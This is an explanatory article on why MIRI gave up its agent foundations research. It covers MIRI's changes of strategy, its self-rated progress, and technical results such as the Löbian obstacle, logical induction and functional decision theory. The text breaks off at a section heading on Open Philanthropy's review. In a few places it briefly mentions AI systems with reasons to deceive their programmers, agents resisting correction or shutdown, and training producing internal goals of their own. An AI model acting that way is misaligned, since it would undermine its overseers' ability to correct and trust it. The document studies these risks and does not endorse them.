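# MIRI's Retreat from Agent Foundations Research and the Rise of Empirical Alignment Work

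## MIRI, its changes of direction, and four explanations for them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to reduce the danger advanced artificial intelligence poses to humanity. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main work, which led to a programme called agent foundations. Its researchers tried to understand reasoning, decision-making and the pursuit of goals well enough to make the problem of controlling very capable AI clear enough to solve. MIRI gave up the programme in stages. Its leaders moved their main effort to a largely secret engineering programme in 2017, turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and parted with the agent foundations team in June 2024. Meanwhile, other groups built up empirical alignment research, in which researchers train, measure or inspect existing AI systems and test ideas by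 experiment.

### The alignment problem and deep learning

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend. It gets harder as systems become more capable, because people cannot easily check or correct a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as humans, and "superintelligence" to mean one that does it much better. A person's "timelines" are their guesses at how many years remain until AGI.

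Nearly all of today's leading AI comes from deep learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training means finding good settings for them. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly on the training examples. A computer then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a huge number of times. The procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it is

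θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss along each parameter, and η for the size of the step.

Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows or can simply read them off the numbers. Nate Soares, who had led MIRI since 2015, explained the worry in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced humans who want things that only tended to go along with spreading genes, and who invented birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system that scores well on the target its engineers chose while aiming internally at something else.

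### Chronology, 2000 to 2024

Most of the dates below come from MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, in which Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, reviewed each phase of the institute's history. The dates of the early conferences come from the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

| Date | MIRI's main effort | Agent foundations at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute to hasten smarter-than-human AI | None |
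| About 2003 | The institute turns to alignment, then under the name "Friendly AI" | None |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning; the yearly Singularity Summit | None |
| 2013 | Mathematical research, under the new name MIRI | Becomes the main work |
| 2014 | The same | MIRI publishes its first research agenda |
| 2016 | Research on two agendas, the newer one on machine learning | Continues |
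| 2017 | A new engineering-heavy research programme | Continues beside it |
| 2018 | The same; most results now stay internal by default | Continues |
| December 2020 | Soares writes that the 2017 programme has largely failed | Continues |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan; writing up background views | Continues, with no attempt to expand the team |
| 2023 | Policy first, with communications in support (announced January 2024) | Continues |
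| June 2024 | The same | The team leaves MIRI |

MIRI's founding purpose was nearly the opposite of its present one. In 2000, Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but after looking into it, he decided this was completely wrong.

In 2013 MIRI gave up outreach to make room for mathematics, a choice it would reverse ten years later. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013) distinguished philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely (how to extrapolate human values, for instance), from mathematics problems, which a newcomer could start on at once. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems over time. It doubted the value of further outreach, and thought the universities of Oxford and Cambridge could do that with more prestige. It also thought mathematics would win academic "traction" more easily than speculative strategy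 papers, because a mathematician can enjoy a well-posed problem without sharing any view about AI. It reported as an encouraging sign that Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on a draft result within hours. So MIRI already wanted recognition from other researchers when it turned to mathematics.

MIRI's own researchers also worked on machine learning, not just outsiders. In August 2016, MIRI divided its researchers between agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda (MIRI, 2016). Soares expected strong results from agent foundations and "modest progress" from the machine learning work.

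### 2017, 2020 and 2024

The documents don't support the story that MIRI tried agent foundations, admitted failure and quit. Readers often arrive at that story by merging three of the later events.

MIRI shifted its main effort in 2017. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it reported that its senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely. They cited, among other things, AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players using few new ideas. They planned exploratory work that they would keep private until at least late that year. By December, according to its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI was seeking software engineers for these new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda". Soares later said that the new programme aimed to find foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent and would be transparent from the outset, and that the older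 problems remained a major focus.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update (2020) that the non-public project he had been most excited about, the engineering programme begun in 2017, "has, at this point, largely failed". The same update described Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames are a way of modelling agency, and infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Both belong to the agent foundations tradition.

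People got MIRI's change of direction wrong from early on. The forum post *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* first said that MIRI had apparently given up on its main approach to "agent foundations". An edit then changed the phrase to "understanding agency" and linked to a comment on MIRI's continuing work under the original agenda. Some of the confusion comes from the term "agent foundations", which can mean any research into what agency is, including the 2017 programme, or only the line of work that began with the 2014 agenda. The narrower sense is the useful one here.

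MIRI stopped doing agent foundations research in 2024. On 14 June, its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

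Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's top priority in 2017, but MIRI continued the research for another seven years before closing it down. The demotion and the closure therefore need not have the same cause.

### Epistemic cultures and how they compete

Some of the proposed explanations concern MIRI's own judgement of its research. Others concern its surroundings, and the sociology of science has a useful term for discussing those. An "epistemic culture" is the set of shared practices by which a research community makes knowledge and decides what counts as a result. Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compared laboratories in high energy physics and molecular biology and found that the two fields produced knowledge in different ways. Affinity, necessity and historical accident all shape a community's practices, so two communities can both be careful and still disagree about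 whether a piece of work has established anything.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which treats the field as a single community held together by web forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as by research. For MIRI's history, the more interesting division is within that community, between empirical alignment research and conceptual alignment research, which proceeds by argument, definition and proof, often about systems that do not yet exist.

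MIRI described progress as "deconfusion", meaning that people become able to think about a topic without talking nonsense, whether or not they gain a usable tool. Judgments of MIRI can depend heavily on whether one accepts that standard. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without the concept, "MIRI's efforts would strike me as mostly inane". Soares quoted her remark in a 2018 essay, where he also complained that AI had no venue for reporting that one had become slightly less confused about something.

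If two such cultures compete, they compete for at least three things. The first is money. Each side's share matters more than the total, since in a growing field both can receive more money while one becomes marginal. The second is recruits, especially those who could do either kind of work, since they tend to pick up the standards of the place where they train. The third is the authority to say what counts as progress. It is the hardest to measure and probably the most important, because funders and students look to whoever holds it before they decide what to fund or study. For example, in its notice of a 2017 grant to MIRI (2017), the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recalled that a year earlier it had found MIRI's approach unconvincing compared with other research directions and had also had difficulty evaluating its technical quality.

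Writing software does not by itself move a group from a theoretical culture to an empirical one. MIRI hired engineers for the 2017 programme and ran experiments, but Soares warned applicants that the new work would probably not persuade anyone who was unpersuaded by its earlier theory. The evidence of progress was still mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

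### Four explanations and what would test them

**The research stalled by its own standards.** On this account, MIRI saw that the mathematics had stopped producing deconfusion. A run of missed forecasts, or team members abandoning the central questions, would support this explanation. Continued results that MIRI valued, up to the time it let the team go, would count against it. In 2017 MIRI rated its progress in 2015 and 2016 on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It gave 5 in both years to logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (roughly, how a reasoner should handle unproved mathematical claims and learn about a world that contains it), 3 in both years to decision theory, and 3 then 4 to Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. It gave lower scores to error tolerance (1 in both years) and value specification (1 then 2), the areas where it filed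 most of its machine learning agenda. These are MIRI's ratings of its own work, and they stop seven years before the end. Soares forecast weaker public results for 2017, but partly because fewer hours would go into them, so a later decline could be a result of the research getting lower priority rather than the reason for it.

A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (2025), called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a later research push involving many people had produced essentially nothing. This is evidence against the explanation that Agent Foundations research had stalled, though a fundraising thread is a friendly place to make that judgement.

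**The research was too slow for the time thought to remain.** This differs from a stall because the research could have been advancing steadily. When Soares gave up on the 2017 programme, he cited its pace, the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AGI. A change in any one of these can make adequate progress inadequate. The explanation gains support if estimates of the time left fell before the decisions, and if the people deciding said that they would have continued with more time. There is some sign that estimates fell. In 2017, MIRI's combined estimate put medium-to-high probability on AGI not being developed by 2035. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation was that AGI was nine years away, or due in about 2032. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough.

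This explanation would be weaker if evidence showed that the leaders had held equally short timelines for years while paying for the work, or that they had expected little from it even given decades. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development, which would give researchers more time, and one reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI would not then sponsor research during the halt. If lack of time had been the only objection, MIRI would probably have kept some involvement in the work.

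**Empirical work drew away money, recruits and recognition.** Evidence for this explanation would include funders who made experiments a condition of support, researchers who left mathematics for laboratories, and strong candidates who never applied. A decision by leaders who had ample funds and little regard for the empirical work would count against it. MIRI's accounts don't fit easily with the simplest version, that MIRI was short of money. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and held no formal winter fundraiser. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy had given it a total of over $14.7 million. But MIRI spent much of its money while the engineering programme came first, and its accounts don't show what a mathematician working on agent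 foundations could raise alone. Separate evidence is needed on whether empirical work drew away recruits and recognition.

**Policy became a better opportunity.** Bourgon's January 2024 update contains the evidence for this explanation. ChatGPT had changed the public conversation, Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* had been received better than MIRI expected, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doom. If MIRI's leaders still had real hope in agent foundations at the end of 2022 and moved people off it once politicians began to listen, the opportunity in policy explains the change. If they had lost that hope earlier, policy only filled a gap. Bourgon's wording allows for either, since he considered policy very unlikely to succeed and every other known plan even less likely. Lisa Thiergart, a member of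 MIRI's staff, disagreed about how to respond to the opportunity. She argued in the update's notes that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that it should hire more empirical researchers.

All four explanations can be true together, but the effect of shortening timelines is especially hard to separate from the effect of competition. Deep learning's success led people to expect AGI sooner, which made slow mathematical research look less likely to succeed before AGI arrived. It also gave empirical researchers capable systems to experiment on, rich companies to employ them, and results that outsiders could check. ChatGPT, also a product of deep learning, created opportunities in policy too. Timelines would have shortened and empirical work would have grown in the same years even if only one of them, or neither, had influenced MIRI, so their timing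 is very weak evidence about which one mattered.

Better evidence would come from people who faced only one of the two pressures. A funder with long timelines who still preferred experiments would show that competition had an effect without the deadline. A leader with short timelines and secure funding who dropped the mathematics, while thinking just as poorly of the empirical alternatives, would show that the deadline had an effect without competition.

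## What agent foundations research tried to do and what it produced

Whether agent foundations research stalled depends on what MIRI wanted from it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three challenges for the builders of a very capable AI system. They need to make it pursue its goals reliably, specify good goals precisely, and ensure that it cooperates when they correct their mistakes. Most of the questions that mathematicians could start on immediately concerned reliability, and MIRI called this part of the agenda "highly reliable agent design".

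### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued that tests alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its testers. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation of only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system would find stranger shortcuts, so its builders should not only test it but also understand why it ought to work.

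Their model for this kind of understanding was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player, which builds the whole tree of possible moves and replies and then works backwards from the finished games to the best move now. No computer can build that tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts approximate. Before anyone had that description, even clever people were confused about whether a machine could play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that none could, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. This was a bet, since chess has exact rules and nobody knew whether intelligence has an ideal form simple enough to write down. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that some of the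 theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

MIRI's researchers chose problems that few others were studying, that would help with alignment more than with making AI capable, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system. For example, a system with reasons to deceive its programmers should not be trusted to work out how to prevent deception. The researchers also expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". About ten years later, MIRI let the team go and gave lack of time as a reason, so its leaders no longer believed the work would help if such systems arrived soon.

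Reliable agent design comprised four problems. One was to describe how an agent should model a world that contains the agent. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, the predictor considers every environment that a computer program could generate, favours the simpler ones and predicts the next observation. Marcus Hutter later extended the theory to agents that act. In both theories the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, and the world can alter or destroy that hardware. MIRI called the task of redoing Solomonoff's theory for such an agent "naturalized induction". A related puzzle concerns goals. Suppose an agent's job is to make diamonds, and its programmers define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent later switches to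 a model of the world based on quantum physics, it needs some way to find the carbon atoms in the new model.

Decision theory recommends choosing an action by working out what would happen after each available one and taking the best. This is hard to define for a computer program, because the program will in fact take only one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other. Defecting then yields 1 more whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1 each. But two copies of the same program cannot choose differently, so the only possible results are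 2 each and 1 each. A better theory has to account for this logical link, and also handle a near-copy that behaves the same way only 98% of the time.

A third problem, logical uncertainty, arises because reasoners have limited time to think. Someone could have complete plans of a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes and still not know which chute the ball will use, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this person's uncertainty, since it assumes that reasoners already know every logical consequence of what they know.

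The last of the four was Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An AI system might build or become something smarter than itself, and it should have good grounds for trusting the result. It has to reason about its successor in general terms, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter.

Besides reliable agent design, the agenda covered how a system could learn what to value and how to make it "corrigible", so that it does not resist correction. A small version of the corrigibility problem is to specify preferences for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but does not want to cause or prevent the press.

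In *Embedded Agency* (2018, later revised), Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski recast all this as a single difficulty. Existing theories describe agents that stand apart from the world, and nobody knew how to describe good reasoning for an agent that is part of it. They also gave more prominence to the danger that parts of one system might work against each other, for instance if training produced an internal process with goals of its own.

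### Deconfusion as a standard of success

MIRI judged its work on all these problems by deconfusion, which Nate Soares illustrated in 2018 with infinity. At ten, he was puzzled about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as puzzled. By twenty he was no longer confused, even though he was a worse mathematician than they had been, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

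His other example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, but he could convey the intuitions that guided him only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few lines of mathematics that anyone with the training could use. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notebooks "at best", and saw little point in pressing it on other scientists before somebody had distilled it.

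The comparison leaves out that Faraday's contemporaries could repeat his experiments and see a wire move, even if they could not follow all his intuitions. This gave them good reason to think his ideas had merit decades before Maxwell formalized them. MIRI could show no comparable effects, so outsiders had to judge its intuitions directly.

They had little evidence to judge by, since a researcher who feels less confused may simply be mistaken. Soares noted that a deconfusing insight usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, so it seldom looks like much of an achievement. He wrote that MIRI's best-known paper excited him because people could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could do a few years earlier, and not because of any particular theorem or algorithm. An outsider can check a proof, but must share much of MIRI's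 outlook to agree that it marks progress on alignment.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied Vingean reflection using agents that act only on proofs. The announcement of their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

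Suppose agent A is deciding whether to build agent B. Both reason in the same formal system T, for example Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. B will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. A will build B only after finding a proof in T that everything B does will be safe. Write □φ for "T proves φ". A cannot go through B's future actions one at a time, so it would like to argue as follows:

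1. If B takes an action b, then B has found a proof that b is safe: □Safe(b).
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe: □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So whatever B does is safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's program. Line 2 looks harmless, because A relies on T for its own decisions. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules it out:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

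When φ is "b is safe", T can prove line 2 only if it already proves that b is safe. A needs line 2 for every action B might consider, so T would have to prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones. Trusting T about every sentence is worse, because T would then have to prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would also prove the false statement 0 = 1, which would make T inconsistent and its proofs of safety worthless.

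The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Axiom K: □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Axiom 4: □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods supply. In effect, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ", so T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

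1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). Necessitation and axiom K turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. Axiom 4 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give φ.

MIRI called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy meet the same conditions and become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like ψ.

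A can trust B if A's system consists of B's system, T, plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. But B, which has only T, can then trust only a weaker successor, so each generation loses some strength. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

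Looser standards of trust cause a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) described as the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent has to press a button some day, but any day will do. Today it reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which it trusts to get the button pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the two results as a dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust without a reason can put things off forever.

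One objection is that no practical AI system will decide by proving theorems in Peano arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this in 2014 and answered that similar obstacles had appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. However, Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents could trust their successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, with probabilistic methods as a partial workaround. The result therefore rules out one kind of guarantee, a complete proof from inside the same system. It leaves largely open how far a system could trust its successor on the weaker evidence that engineers would have.

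In 2018, Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem by accident, while working mainly on the newer research programme. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in its review of 2018. It also reported that Sam Eisenstat had separately solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about logic.

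Soares's paper seems never to have come out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, March 2025) reviews the history of tiling. For agents that reason by logical proof, it cites only Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper and reports that this approach ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. Demski had worked at MIRI for years and would presumably have cited a colleague's solution if it had been published. Without the paper, outsiders cannot tell whether the solution was correct or what it assumed.

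### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem, logical induction, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but this doesn't help someone who hasn't calculated the digit yet.

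Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this impossible standard with one based on a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile a slow "deductive process" publishes proved theorems day by day. Traders are computer programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. A trader counts as efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion is then:

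A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

To exploit the market is to make unlimited profit at limited risk. To define this exactly, let Tᵢ be the trader's orders on day i, and let Dₙ be the set of theorems published by day n. A "world" W is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that respects the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Now value everything the trader has bought and sold, on every day n and in every world that agrees with Dₙ:

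{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W agrees with Dₙ }

The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

The simplest case is a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. Once a proof appears, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before then.

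The criterion also rules out bad odds. Suppose a market keeps charging 0.30 for a kind of sentence that proves true only one time in ten. A trader who sells a share receives 30 cents and pays out $1 if the sentence proves true. Over ten typical sales it takes in $3.00 and pays out $1.00, for a profit of $2.00, and this profit grows without limit as sales continue. The trader has to control its risk, because every sentence still unsettled might prove true, and each would lose it 70 cents net. If it never has more than ten sales unsettled, it can lose at most $7 on them. If the sentences it sells also keep proving true about one time in ten, the trader exploits the market, so no logical inductor can keep the price at 0.30.

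Garrabrant and colleagues proved the general version. If a logical inductor keeps giving certain sentences a probability of around 80%, and the share of them that are true converges, then it converges to around 80%. The share does not always converge. In their example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π too distant to calculate in time. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but this looks much too low after a huge block of true sentences and much too high after the next false block.

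Their main theorem is that for any deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. They then derived many desirable properties from the criterion alone. The probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they are fully consistent. If distant digits of π are unpredictable, a logical inductor comes to assign about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7. If a series of theorems is quick to write down but takes longer and longer to prove, then from some point on the market prices the nth theorem close to $1 by day n, however long its proof will take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing the rest.

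A logical inductor can also hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, even though self-reference can create paradoxes. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and everyone should sell, so no price is right. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a trader's orders to change smoothly as the price changes. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

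The algorithm works by brute force. It lists every efficient trader, gives each one a limited budget and a small weight, and merges them into a single giant trader. Each day it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing. These prices prevent any single trader from exploiting the market, because if one could, the giant trader could too.

The algorithm is impractical, and Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal". The number of traders grows without end, and most of them are useless. The guarantees hold only eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. If one could, a program could also determine whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting that long and checking whether the market gave it a probability near 1. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every sentence. The user also can't direct the algorithm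 to work on a particular question. A cut-down version with a few simple traders might still be useful, but Garrabrant and colleagues left that to be tested by experiment.

The theorem supports Soares's claim that people could now write down a theory where they couldn't before, with the qualification that Demski had published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities also become consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues added sensible behaviour before the proofs arrive. This is the part that matters for a reasoner with limited time, so it was a real advance on existing work.

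### Decision theory, oracles and new models of agency

Functional decision theory builds on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the later updateless decision theory of Wei Dai, an independent researcher. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute. It picks the output that would have the best results if every system computing the function produced it. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Applying the theory in general requires defining what the world would be like if a function had a different output from the one it has. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals from the 2014 agenda, and logical induction did not solve it either.

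Löb's theorem helped in a special case. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then each has the proof it needs, and both cooperate. This has the form □φ → φ, with φ standing for "both cooperate", so by Löb's theorem φ is provable and they cooperate. A program that always defects gains nothing against them, because they will find no proof that it cooperates.

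Reflective oracles address the problem of an agent that is part of the world it models. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a given figure, even when the program itself uses the oracle. If the probability exactly equals the figure, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids the kind of contradiction that arose with the self-referring price. No real computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but agents equipped with one can model a world that contains agents as powerful as themselves, which Solomonoff's and Hutter's ideal agents cannot do.

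Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, represent an agent and its environment as a table. Each row is a choice open to the agent, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. Researchers can divide the same possible worlds into agent and environment in many ways and study how the divisions relate, for instance when one agent forms part of another. Most theories of agency instead assume a lasting agent with fixed inputs and outputs.

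Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, allows hypotheses to be incomplete so that an agent can cope when the real world isn't on its list of hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian one can leave some of it open. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to be 0 without constraining the others. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the possibilities left open. MIRI found the theory interesting mainly because it seemed to apply to so many of the old problems, including decision theory and embedded agency.

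### MIRI's forecasts of its own progress

MIRI rated its progress from 1 to 5 after each year and published forecasts of the ratings in advance. Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and he and Garrabrant scored them. The table, from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), gives each forecast followed by the score.

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, scored 5 | 5, scored 5 | 2, scored 2 |
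| Decision theory | 3, scored 3 | 3, scored 3 | 3, scored 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, scored 3 | 1, scored 4 | 1, scored 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, scored 1 | 3, scored 1 | 1, scored 2 |
| Value specification | 1, scored 1 | 3, scored 2 | 1, scored 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high, so MIRI showed no sign of regularly promising more than it delivered. But it misjudged which areas would progress. It expected modest progress on error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016 and got almost none, while Vingean reflection went much better than forecast in 2016 and 2017. Work on how an agent should reason was advancing faster than work on how people could correct it. MIRI later merged most of both areas into a category called "robust delegation", and pointed out that this made its 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were, because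 the errors cancelled out.

These scores are weak evidence because MIRI rated its own work and based each score mostly on the year's most important result. A single paper could therefore raise a category to 5. Logical induction, which came out in September 2016, probably accounts for that year's top score.

Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018, and no category did better than he expected. He forecast 3 for embedded world-models, the new name for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, but gave it 1. Decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, and robust delegation scored 1 against a forecast of 2. A miscellaneous category and the alignment of a system's own parts both scored 2, as forecast, the latter mainly because of a forthcoming paper on how training can produce systems with goals of their own. MIRI called the published results "interesting (though not groundbreaking)".

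These scores can't show whether the research slowed down before the team left in 2024. The most successful category fell from 5 to 2 to 1 in two years, but MIRI began keeping most results internal in 2018. Garrabrant scored only what MIRI had published, and more of the work stayed private than he had expected. MIRI warned that the scores did not reflect its view of its overall progress. It registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

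### What the research had achieved by 2024

In 2018 Soares listed what he regarded as MIRI's successes in deconfusion. Some are ideas that had spread, such as the belief that AI accidents are an important risk. Others are problem statements, including corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle. Logical induction, reflective oracles and robust cooperation are mathematical results, and their proofs don't depend on MIRI's view of AI.

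MIRI counts a well-stated problem as progress, and also a proof that an attractive idea fails. By that standard the Löbian obstacle was a success, because it replaced a vague hope that an AI system could vouch for its successor with an exact account of why the simplest version of that idea fails. Logical induction was a larger success. Soares wrote that it had slightly improved MIRI's understanding of how to reason under logical uncertainty, though MIRI was "not fully out of the dark".

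The results look more modest when compared with the agenda's goals. According to *Embedded Agency*, the theorems on trust in successors covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any result above a set threshold. When Demski and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2025, they knew of no published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, although one of the theory's attractions was that an agent using it should have no wish to change. They wrote that tiling theorems had "a long way to go" before they could offer much practical advice. There was still no general theory of logical counterfactuals. None of the theorems shows how to make a trained neural network pursue an intended goal, but Soares had written in 2018 that this was never the point of working on such problems.

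## The 2016 and 2017 reviews of MIRI's research by its largest funder

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found its research very hard to judge, because MIRI worked outside academia, many of its questions belonged to no single academic subject, and few people had the background to assess its answers. So Open Philanthropy organised a review. The review is the fullest record of what qualified outsiders thought of agent foundations while that was still MIRI's main work.

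### How Open Philanthropy ran the review

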